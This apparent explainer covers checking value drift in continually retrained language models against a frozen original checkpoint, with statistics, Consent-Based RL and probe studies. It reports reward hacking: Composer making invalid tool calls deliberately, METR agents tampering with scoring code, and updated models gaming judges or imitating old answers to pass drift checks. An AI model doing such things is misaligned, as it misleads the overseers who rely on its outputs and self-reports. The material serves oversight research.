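# Using a saved original model to check what an updated model says about itself

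## What is compared, and why keep the original model

Developers may keep training an AI language model after releasing it, and this can change which of its aims takes priority when two conflict. For example, it might no longer put honesty first in situations where it once did. Developers can ask the updated model whether its priorities have changed, but it may be wrong about itself. One proposed remedy is to keep a copy of the model from before this training and compare the updated model with it. Developers can ask the updated model questions that the original has already answered and compare the answers, or they can run the original again to question the updated model and judge its replies.

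### Weights, checkpoints and further training

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what text should follow its input. Training adjusts the weights step by step to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. The weights stay fixed once training stops, and a developer can save them to a file. A copy of the weights saved at one moment is called a checkpoint. Anyone with the checkpoint, the program and suitable hardware can load the same model later.

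Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, built two successive versions of its coding model Composer on the same checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Some developers leave the main weights unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour. Removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. The original model, or baseline, is the checkpoint that developers keep unchanged for comparison. The updated model is the same model after further training, whether or not its values have changed.

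AI models are usually trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). A frozen model doesn't learn from its users, so tests run before release still describe it afterwards. Evaluators lose that assurance with continual learning, meaning training that continues after release. Google's *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes it as a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without forgetting older ones. This is hard because neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task makes them worse at old ones. The Oxford essay points out that what a model learned about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, so further learning can overwrite it too.

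### How far released models keep learning

Developers still update the best-known models by releasing new versions. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's AI newsletter, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon among the releases of autumn 2026. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable of their day, and was probably some way off. Since then, no laboratory appears to have announced that it updates a flagship model's weights while customers are using it.

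These models do adapt between versions, but mostly by keeping notes. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Anthropic's Claude Code writes notes on their preferences. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a further procedure, which Anthropic's researchers call dreaming, in which Claude rereads its own notes between sessions and corrects them. In one test, Claude was playing the video game Pokémon Red and had noted a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Working from that note, it fell off the same ledge three times and did not reach the next city. After it checked its notes against the session log and corrected the entry, it reached the city in just under two thousand steps.

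All of that happened in text files. An engineer can read a file and delete a bad entry, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one learned pattern from a model's weights. Notes still matter when comparing two versions of a model, because the same weights can produce different behavior when given different notes.

Cursor is the clearest case of a company that does update weights in use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a user accepts or rejects feeds the next round of training. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) reports that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours, whereas most providers release a named model every few months. He illustrates the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected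 one and 0 if the model makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated, but it also depends on what users do with the suggestions.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the updated model, as often as every five hours. At that pace, the company would produce about 1,750 checkpoints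 a year.

Other firms are building services that let ordinary businesses do something similar. The startup Trajectory lets companies connect an open model to their applications and retrain it on feedback. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* lists Decagon, which sells customer-service AI, as one of Trajectory's clients, but does not say how often any client retrains.

Research is ahead of practice. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) argues that existing models cannot move what they pick up in a conversation into their long-term weights, and proposes a scheduled offline phase in which they do so. The experiments fed documents, not user conversations, to open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that Google has said nothing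 about using the method in its products.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's values or behaviour that builds up over later training and that its developers did not intend. If a shop retrains its model on a new price list, the change in the model's answers about prices is not drift, because the shop intended it.

Jackson and colleagues report two small examples from their own work on Composer. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example would not count against it. The engineers fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written.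 Without a fix, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply. The team saw the trend in the company's monitoring and changed the reward.

Both habits were easy to count. A growing willingness to distort the truth slightly would be much harder to count, so it is a more useful example here. Suppose a retailer deploys a customer-service model and retrains it every week for a year on its own conversations, with a reward that depends on closed sales. After fifty-two rounds, the retailer asks the model whether it would mislead a customer to close a sale.

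Such a reward does not measure how the model closed the sale. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on agents that learn on the job, compares models to people, who often get better at manipulating others when they work in sales or negotiation and can become less honest about their hours when they bill by the hour. The analogy makes this kind of drift plausible for models but does not show that it happens. The essay also describes a published experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI authorship, so the training at least rewarded concealment.

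Besides poor incentives, the essay describes two other ways a model's values can change. One is reflection. An agent that finds two of its goals in conflict may rank one above the other, then save that conclusion and use it in later work. The retailer's model, for example, might decide that the purpose of honesty was always to satisfy customers. The other is spread between copies. When many instances of one model share a memory or an update, a conclusion reached in one conversation turns up in all of them. The essay expresses cautious hope that training a model's character will get better at resisting such changes, and suggests a small amount of this training before each new release. Its main concern is updates that nobody can read and that have no limit, because a model that learns this way can end up arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested.

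That distance is the first reason to keep the original. A company that releases often will naturally check each version against the one before it, and many small changes can each pass that check. If the retailer accepts any weekly update that raises the share of misleading replies by no more than one percentage point over the previous week, an increase of half a point a week passes every time and adds up to 26 points after a year. With the same limit, a check against the original would fail in the third week. Researchers already use a fixed reference for other purposes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 preprint in which an open model edited its own weights to do better at mathematics. Each session began from the original weights, and the researchers measured each gain against them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests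 a similar rule for regulators, under which a model must stay within some measurable distance of its tested state or be tested again.

### Why one answer cannot settle it

A self-report is what a model says when asked about its own values or likely behaviour. The retailer's model says it would not mislead a customer. Drift is a difference between two moments, so this answer alone cannot show it. If the model had said it would mislead a customer, the retailer would still know little about drift, because the original might have said the same, or the year's training might have made the model more candid about a willingness to mislead customers that was there from the start.

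The other difficulty is that retraining adjusted the same weights that produce the self-report, so the model may have changed how it describes itself as well as what it describes. For example, at the start of the year the model would have counted it as misleading to stay silent about a cancellation fee that would stop a customer from buying. By the end of the year it might count only an outright false statement, so it could answer "no" in good faith while doing what it would earlier have called misleading. A change in the standard by which someone rates themselves, with no change in the thing rated, is called recalibration. In the retailer's case, a changed standard could hide a real change in conduct. It is also possible that the model learned "no" as the proper reply long before release, and that fifty-two rounds of training on sales conversations changed its conduct but not that reply.

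*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent with a detailed record of its past actions could explain them better, provided it is honest. Such a record would help with part of this, because the model could see that it had kept quiet about the fee. But the model would still use its present standard to judge whether that was misleading.

If developers could read a model's values directly from its weights, they would not have to rely on what it says about itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would like tools that could show whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal have survived the latest updates, but it says that mature tools of this kind do not exist. For now, developers can question the updated model and compare its answers with the original model's.

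### The two checks

For the logged-answer check, the retailer asks the original model a list of questions before the first retraining and saves the replies, called the logged answers. At the end of the year, it asks the updated model the same questions and compares the two sets of replies. If several changed from "no" in January to "it depends on the customer" in December, that would be a reason to look more closely.

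For a fair comparison, the retailer has to save the exact wording of the questions, the standing instructions the model received before each conversation, any notes it could consult, and the settings under which it ran. Models choose their words partly at random, and one setting controls how much, so the same question can get different replies on different runs. The retailer should therefore ask each question many times and record how often each answer comes up. Suppose the original answers yes in 2 runs out of 100 and the updated model in 7 out of 100. The gap is 5 percentage points, and its standard error, √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)/*n*), is about 2.9 points, so chance could well have produced it. With the same rates over 1,000 runs each, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

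The retailer also has to keep the questions and replies out of the next week's training data. Otherwise the model may learn to pass the check, a danger that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises about any evaluation of a model that never stops learning.

The logged-answer check does not require anyone to run the original model again. A customer who only rents access to a model over the internet, and never holds its weights, can do the check by recording answers while the original is still available. The check can only cover questions asked during that recording. If the retailer first thinks to ask about the cancellation fee in June, and the original is gone, it has no January answer to compare.

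Using the frozen original as the interviewer removes that limit. The retailer loads the original checkpoint, tells it that it will be questioning a later version of itself, and passes messages between the two. The original asks whether the updated model would mislead a customer, then follows up by asking what it would do if the customer never asked about the fee. At the end the original gives its assessment, for instance whether the replies fit the values it would itself describe, and people read both the assessment and the conversation. The interview doesn't change the original's weights, so it can start another interview next week from the same state. The retailer can also ask the original new questions at any time, and so in effect add to the log.

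To do this, the retailer needs the checkpoint and the software and hardware to run it. This is easy for a business that started from an open model, but most customers of a closed model can't do it and depend on the developer to keep old versions running. A few companies have promised to keep old weights. Several researchers have proposed using an earlier checkpoint as a judge.

The logged-answer check uses only the original model's replies, and people or a program compare the answers. The frozen interviewer also uses the original's judgement, so it can follow up on an evasive reply that a fixed list of questions would miss, but any fault in that judgement affects the verdict. The updated model inherits most of its traits from the original, including its blind spots, which are differences that a model cannot perceive or reliably fails to report. The two models may therefore make the same mistakes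 more often than chance would produce. These are called correlated errors. For example, if the original never treated silence about a cancellation fee as misleading, the January log contains a confident "no", the updated model's December answer matches it, and the interviewer notices no problem.

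## Published proposals to use an earlier checkpoint as judge

The most detailed published proposal to use a frozen original as a judge is *Consent-Based RL*, a blog post about reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The author worries that nobody can write a reward function that is right in every complex situation, so a model that starts with good values may lose them by learning whatever scores well. The post proposes that the original model read each attempt and approve it before training uses it.

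### How Consent-Based RL works

The post's example is someone learning to make deliveries as fast as possible. Learners have to explore, so on one attempt this one cuts across the kerb, runs over pedestrians and arrives early. Ordinary training would reinforce that. The proposal changes the procedure:

1. The model attempts the task, and the developers keep a record of each attempt, called an episode.
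2. The first checkpoint, saved before this training began, reads each episode and approves or rejects it.
3. The developers train only on approved episodes.
4. They save more checkpoints as training continues, and those judge episodes too.
5. If the checkpoints disagree about an episode, a person reads it, and the developers investigate what happened in training around the point where the verdict changed.

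The last step is useful because it shows when the change happened. Suppose the retailer from the earlier example saved a checkpoint after each of its fifty-two weekly updates. The original rejects a transcript in which the model didn't disclose a cancellation fee, but December's checkpoint approves it. If the verdict flipped only once, the retailer can find the week with at most six judgements by testing the checkpoint halfway through the year, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the flip, and so on. If the verdict wavered for months, the retailer would need many more judgements. Even a single flip in week 31 might only be the point at which a gradual change became large enough to alter the verdict.

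The scheme depends on the first checkpoint having good values. The author thinks the best current models arguably do, links to a post by Ryan Greenblatt that disagrees, and replies that those models seemed misaligned after training in coding environments much like reinforcement learning. On that view, the judge should be a checkpoint from before such training. A business that starts from a released model usually can't get such a checkpoint, because the developer has already done a lot of reinforcement learning on the model.

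The post reports no experiment. Its author expects the method to cost far more than ordinary training at first, and to recover that cost when the next generation of models turns out more reliable. Another post, *Fake alignment till you make alignment*, suggests that a more sophisticated and tested version "could just work" once a model has a solid disposition to be good.

### A frozen original in use

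The proposal cites a related working method from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model with 12 billion weights, to make fewer false factual claims. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the text it is processing has some property. A stronger model with web search labelled claims as supported or false, and the probes learned to imitate those labels. During training, the updated model had to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim, and the probes scored the result. The probes read the activity of the frozen original as it processed the updated model's text, so training could change what the updated model wrote but not how the original represented a false claim.

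The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer errors. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 came from those corrections fixing the errors they addressed. The 58% therefore measures the effect of the whole pipeline and doesn't show how much freezing the judge contributed.

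Prasad and colleagues found that their probes compared favourably with asking the original model to judge in words. They note that a model can represent a fact internally but fail to state it accurately. A saved original model that interviews the updated one also judges in words, so it may miss things that its own weights represent.

A fixed measuring tool can also become inaccurate when the model it measures changes. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, fitted a probe on an original model to detect whether a problem's answer can be derived, then applied it unchanged to later checkpoints. On one starting model the probe was 99% accurate, and a score above zero meant "derivable". In the ten collapsed runs from that model, underivable problems averaged between +2 and +13, so the original cut-off of zero put the typical one on the derivable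 side. Derivable problems scored higher, between +22 and +27. On another starting model, where the probe was 90% accurate, a random derivable problem outscored a random underivable one about 90 to 95% of the time in the six collapsed runs.

In this case, the probe's ranking still held, but its pass mark no longer worked. The probe read the updated models' activity, whereas Goodfire's reward probes read the original's, so this failure doesn't directly apply to them. It is still a reason to have a frozen interviewer compare unlabelled old and new replies side by side, as well as asking it for a pass or a fail.

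### From judging actions to judging answers

In *Consent-Based RL*, the judge reads what the model did, and the model is never asked to describe itself. In an interview, the original model reads what the updated model says it would do, which is weaker evidence. A transcript in which the retailer's model did not mention the fee shows its conduct directly, while the statement "I would not mislead a customer" may be false even if the model is sincere.

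Several parts of the proposal do apply to the retailer's case. The judge's standard stays fixed, so if the updated model counts only outright falsehoods as misleading, the original can still apply the older, wider meaning. The retailer can also use several checkpoints as interviewers. If January's and April's both find December's replies evasive and July's does not, the retailer should look at the training between April and July. Human review of disagreements works the same way in both settings. The retailer could also show the original model real transcripts from December along with the interview, to catch a model whose interview answers don't match its conduct.

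An interview takes place after training, so it can't keep a bad episode out of the weights, but it can detect changes that no single episode would reveal. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents that learn from their own experience became less safe even when that experience was benign. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, collects similar cases from ordinary training. In one, rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality made a model mention goblins more often, though a judge reading one nerdy reply would have had no reason to reject it.

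*Consent-Based RL* predicts that language models will foresee some effects of their training. To test this, developers could ask the judge which personality traits an episode would reinforce, train on the episode, and check the prediction. If the judge predicted that the model would become more British, they could compare the trained model with one simply instructed to be British. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* provides some support, finding a generally positive correlation between predicted and actual changes in values, even for narrow training data where the change was not obvious beforehand. It also warns of confounders, and a correlation across datasets does not show that the judge can pick out individual episodes, as the proposal requires.

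No published protocol appears to use an original model to question its successor about its values. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations* has the nearest design. One instance of a model writes a text expressing a chosen value within a type of relationship, such as communal sharing or market exchange, and a second instance infers the value from the text. Recognition was high for Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models. But both instances had the same weights, so there was no drift to detect. The first instance was also instructed to express the value, whereas a drifted model may be unable to detect that its values have changed, or may not disclose it.

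### The person in the box

The proposal's author raises the hardest case for it. Suppose that during the delivery training the model drives into a cardboard box. The original model classifies this as a collision with a box and approves the episode. The updated model, however, has learned that such boxes contain people, so training on the approved episode teaches it that hitting people in boxes is acceptable. The author calls this ontological drift, in which the updated model acquires new concepts while the original's stay the same.

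Something similar could happen to the retailer. Over a year of conversations, its model learns that customers who ask whether a plan "renews on the same card" nearly always think they are buying a single month. If it replies only "Yes, the same card," it misleads them, but the original model would judge the reply accurate and polite because it hasn't learned what these customers believe.

The author's first answer is to use several checkpoints as judges. This works only if the developers saved one after the model learned what was in the box and before it came to accept hitting it, because earlier checkpoints lack the concept and later ones approve. If the gap between those two moments is *d* days and the developers save a checkpoint every *k* days, at least one is certain to fall in the gap when *d* is at least *k*. Otherwise, the chance is *d*/*k*. With weekly checkpoints and a gap of two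 days, that is 2/7, or about 29%. Saving more often helps, but not if the same batch of episodes teaches both things at once, which is plausible when the reward comes from the collisions that reveal the contents. The author concedes that this answer depends on luck.

The author therefore relies on a prediction that an aligned model trained into hitting the box would still call it wrong, just as people who smoke often go on saying that smoking is bad. The prediction follows from shard theory, which the author accepts. The theory holds that training gives an agent many separate learned drives, each triggered by certain situations, rather than a single unified goal. If the prediction is right, the updated model would condemn an episode that the original approves, and the disagreement would alert the developers.

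Some evidence suggests that a model can behave like this while still judging the behaviour wrong. *Misalignment classifiers* discusses agents, observed by the evaluation organization METR, that tampered with the code scoring their work instead of improving their solutions. The agents could report afterwards that this broke the specification. However, an untrained observer would also recognize the rule they broke, so the case doesn't show that a model would keep its judgement about something newly learned if it were continually rewarded for ignoring that judgement. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite contrary evidence, in which training a model on specific kinds of misaligned behaviour produced misalignment in broader contexts. Misalignment that spreads like this may also distort the model's judgement. This answer also relies on the updated model's own account of right and wrong, which the original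 was meant to check.

The remaining answer is to teach the original the missing concept. Developers would train a temporary copy in the new environment, keep its episodes and discard the copy. Then they would train the original to predict those episodes. The author expects the original to learn the same concepts as the updated model because of natural latents, a theoretical idea that different learners modelling the same world tend to arrive at the same underlying variables. To limit the risk that the original would start imitating the behaviour it was predicting, the author would label the episodes as the work of a character called "Naive_Explorer".

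Prasad and colleagues argue for a similar premise, that a model which learns to predict its data should come to represent the variables behind the data. Their probes support this for factual accuracy, at least in a model that had seen a great deal of relevant text. But a model can represent a fact without using it in a verdict, so the original might correctly predict what happens after a collision and still approve collisions. Once trained, it would also no longer be the frozen original, so the developers would need to ask it the old logged questions again and confirm that only its answers about boxes had changed. Nobody appears to have tried any of this.

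An interview is more direct, since the original can ask what the updated model now knows about boxes. If the updated model answers honestly, the original learns the missing fact and can judge accordingly. If it doesn't, the original can't notice the omission. Neither method helps with a difference that both models miss.

### When training can game the judge

A commenter on the post points out that *Consent-Based RL* is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra term in the reward. The model trains on *R* + *J*, where *R* is the task reward and *J* is 0 if the judge approves the episode and −∞ if it rejects it. Training then favours anything the judge approves, including bad conduct that looks good. The commenter adds that this may not be very different from what already happens.

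Another commenter thinks the danger depends on what the model produces. A delivery robot's driving can hardly persuade its judge, but a language model writes the text its judge reads, and it can learn subtle cues that sway the verdict in ways nobody intended. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. The objection also applies to the method of Prasad and colleagues, because they use their frozen original in the reward.

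Leaving rejected episodes out of training without penalizing them does not solve the problem, because training still reinforces whatever gets approved. It also creates a loophole. Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls when it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples. A model under *Consent-Based RL* could similarly benefit from having its worst attempts rejected if a rejection counts against it less than a low score.

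A one-off interview doesn't have this problem as long as its results stay out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with numbers. Suppose that 90% of the available training methods produce a misaligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers add the test to the training objective, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass it, then nearly every model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If they save the test for the end, discard any model that fails and start again with another method, Bayes' rule gives

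0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Getting a model that passes would take between five and six training runs on average, because only 18% pass. The advantage shrinks quickly with a weaker test. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, objects that training on a test is not always worse than holding it out. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test usually reduces the multiplier, but it may raise the starting odds by steering the model towards good values early on. In the example above, training on the test would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%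 to beat the held-out test. Whether it could is an empirical question. The reply also argues that some tests work better on early checkpoints, before a model is capable enough to fake them, which favours interviewing throughout the year over waiting until December.

Repeated testing weakens a held-out interview too. The reply's author concedes in a footnote that successive training runs are unlikely to be independent, since their designers share ideas and may even be the same people. If a retailer's ten candidate models have all drifted and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The retailer should therefore count the failures as evidence about its training method, and not just release the first model that passes.

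### Judging the whole path of change

Both checks compare an original with one updated model. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such comparison is needed because methods that explain a model from a single checkpoint are badly suited to explaining what changed between checkpoints. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to go further and study the whole path that a model takes as it learns. For example, if the share of runs in which the retailer's model admits it would mislead a customer were 2% in January, 9% in July and 2% again in December, comparing only January with December would miss the rise in July.

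They describe a learning system by an internal state *z*, which includes its memories and weights. Its output to a question *x* follows a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), so its answers to the same question can change as *z* changes. Since nobody can evaluate *z* directly, they propose tracking a behavioural profile, meaning what the system can do and tends to do. They cover systems that adapt automatically, through the current conversation, stored notes or weight changes. They exclude one-off fine-tuning and new versions released by a developer, which are still how the best-known models' weights change.

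Ideally, evaluators would test a system that keeps learning after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when systems adapt often and separately for each user. They suggest running many copies through long simulated deployments before release. Evaluators would pause the learning at regular intervals, measure each copy's profile, then resume the learning. They could use the records to train a monitor that takes a system's current state and likely next inputs and forecasts how its behaviour will change.

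The retailer could adapt this to its own checks by making twenty copies of the original, training each on a different simulated year of customers, and having the frozen original interview every copy each month. If one copy in twenty began to give evasive answers in spring, the retailer would know what to look for in the real model. Finding no drift in any of the twenty would not rule it out, because a method that produces drift in 14% of runs still has about a 5% chance of producing none in twenty.

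Pacchiardi and colleagues see two deeper obstacles. Small differences in a system's state or inputs may grow exponentially, as they do in weather, which would make long forecasts fail. A system may also have several attractors, patterns of behaviour it settles into depending on its starting state and what it encounters. Every simulated run could then end in a harmless attractor while some rare sequence of real conversations leads to a harmful one, so simulations can prove that such a danger exists but cannot rule it out. The researchers propose favouring learning rules with predictable long-run effects, limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and pausing or undoing learning when the monitor can no longer track the system.

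They also describe a weakness that applies to a frozen interviewer. Monitors calibrated on the released checkpoint may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure as its reasoning changes. Regular interviews along a path would share that weakness if they all used the same original.

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that a robot that partly chooses its own tasks can score misleadingly well on a fixed benchmark by avoiding situations where it would fail. An interview with an updated model can mislead in a similar way if the model can steer the conversation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It also cautions that simulated users can reveal a system's patterns but can't establish harm to people.

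Practical work on tracking has barely begun. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) measures how an agent's behaviour changes after updates to the written skill files that guide it. It validates the method for one trait, a tendency to seek out data, starting from 63 public skills in a single repository.

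## What a change in answers can prove

Over a year of retraining, the retailer's model may come to value different things, and its answers about what it values may change. Either can happen without the other, so there are four cases.

| | Answers changed | Answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | The model reports the drift, though perhaps not its true size or direction | The old replies survived the training, the model reproduces them on purpose, or the questions are too coarse to register the change |
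| Values the same | Chance, different recording conditions, a new standard for the same word, or more candour | No drift, though a fault from January may still be there |

The retailer can see whether the answers changed (the column), but it wants to know whether the values changed (the row). Bayes' rule works here as it did for a held-out test. Suppose a year of this training changes the values of one model in five, and that 60% of the changed models give different answers, as do 15% of the unchanged ones. If the answers differ, the chance that the values changed rises from 20% to 50%. If they match, it falls to about 11%. These rates are invented, and a real retailer wouldn't know its own.

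### Different answers, same values

One harmless cause is a difference in how the retailer recorded the two sets of answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a set of test questions for detecting changes in a model's dispositions and found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points across server instances. A retailer that kept the original model can remove this difference by running both models on the same server in December, but one that kept only the January log can't.

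The reasoning setting matters more. Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators sometimes switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan asked Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, whether it would take options that expanded its resources or access beyond what its task needed. The unmodified model gave the aligned answer 96% of the time with reasoning on and 83% with it off. If the retailer switched reasoning off in the summer, its model's score could fall by that much without any retraining.

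Asking a model about its state can also change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, and at every turn asked the model to rate a state such as its happiness from 0 to 9. They also trained probes to read the same states from the models' internal activity. Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Asking for a rating shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. The ratings followed the probe reading taken after the question much more closely than the one taken before it.

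These were mood-like states, not values, in models of at most 27 billion weights. Both models in a before-and-after comparison get the same question, so a disturbance that affects them equally doesn't distort the comparison. But the model's answers could change while its values stayed the same if the year's training changed how it reacts to being questioned, recalibrated it, or made it more candid.

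Even when a change in answers is real, comparing the updated model with the original doesn't show what caused it. After Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on only correct medical advice, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the unmodified model's, with reasoning off. Someone comparing only the original with a model trained on bad advice would have blamed the bad advice for the whole drop. Kaplan therefore recommends training a second copy without the questionable part of the data, keeping the dataset size and training settings the same. The retailer could train a copy on the same conversations with a reward that ignores sales. If both copies drift equally, the sales reward is probably not the cause.

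### Same answers, different values

Kaplan also deliberately produced the opposite case. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers, and a chosen share of the answers was subtly harmful. Each trained model then answered 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful answers gave the aligned reply only 1.2 percentage points less often than one trained on correct answers, a difference well within chance. With reasoning off, the same model gave it 30 points less often. A direct reading of its internal activity had moved 71% of the way to that of the model trained entirely on harmful answers. The change appeared in answers given after reasoning only when at least 90% of the training answers were harmful.

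The model does not seem to have been lying, since its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its replies. A little reasoning, often cut off before it finished, shrank the gap from 21 points to 5. The model's behavior also matched its answers. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. If a retailer always left reasoning on, the model's answers would have described the retailer's service correctly but would not have revealed a large change in the weights. The retailer can find such a change by asking every question with reasoning on and off, without access to the model's internals. Kaplan tested two small models, and nobody knows whether reasoning masks as much in larger ones.

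Old answers can also stay the same because nothing in the later training affected them, as with a "no" learned long before release. Kaplan recounts an earlier experiment, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which safety training on chat-style questions made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. More worryingly, the updated model might recognise the questions and reply as the original would have, which it is well placed to do because it has inherited most of the original's habits.

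If the imitation is perfect, no analysis of the answers can detect it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but only one has drifted from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record gets the same input both times, so it must return the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of the runs. Adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help. They give the example of a bibliography, where an invented paper can look as complete as a real one, so a checker has to search the literature to tell them apart.

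The result also applies to the frozen interviewer. If a drifted December model and an undrifted one would give it exactly the same replies, it has to judge them alike. Asking more questions makes a perfect imitation harder to keep up, but in the interview it still reads only what the updated model writes. The original could also read December's customer transcripts, which come from outside the interview.

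### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the retailer puts 200 independent yes/no questions to each model, all about whether it would tell a customer something unwelcome before they pay. The original says yes to 60% and the updated model to 52%. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the difference, is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ 4.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 8-point fall, from a fall of 17.7 points to a rise of 1.7, so the fall could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions to each model, the standard error drops to about 2.2 points and the interval runs from a fall of 12.3 to a fall of 3.7, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

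That calculation treats January's and December's questions as two separate samples. If both models answered the same 200 questions, the retailer can see which answers flipped. If *b* answers went from yes to no and *c* went from no to yes, the standard error of the change is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Suppose 58 answers flipped to no and 42 flipped to yes. The net fall is still 16 answers, or 8 points, and the standard error is about 5.0 points, so pairing the questions did not make the estimate more precise. If only 20 flipped to no and 4 to yes, the net fall is again 8 points, but the standard error is 2.4 points, less than a third of the fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

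*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general rule that the variance of the difference between two models is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Pairing therefore helps more when the two models agree more on individual questions, and an original and its own descendant should agree more than most pairs do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a 164-question coding test on which a typical model gets half the questions right. With separate samples, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing while averaging many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

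Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise from random variation in a model's answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have produced a different score. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that a test would usually catch from 13.2 points to 7.5. On the same assumptions, no number of repeats could lower it below about 6.6. The retailer can ignore the noise from choosing questions if it cares only about these particular ones. To claim something about honesty towards customers in general, it needs more questions, about 1,000 to detect a 3-point difference under the assumptions of another of Miller's examples.

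Rewording old questions is a poor way to enlarge the sample. Kaplan found that answers to different wordings of one question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 180 answers could provide as little information as 60 independent ones. Kaplan therefore treated each question, with all its wordings, as one unit when estimating error.

A developer can check this arithmetic by comparing a model with itself. Kaplan asked every question twice for each of 40 models and settings. The two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The retailer could do the same with the original model in January, before it has any change to explain.

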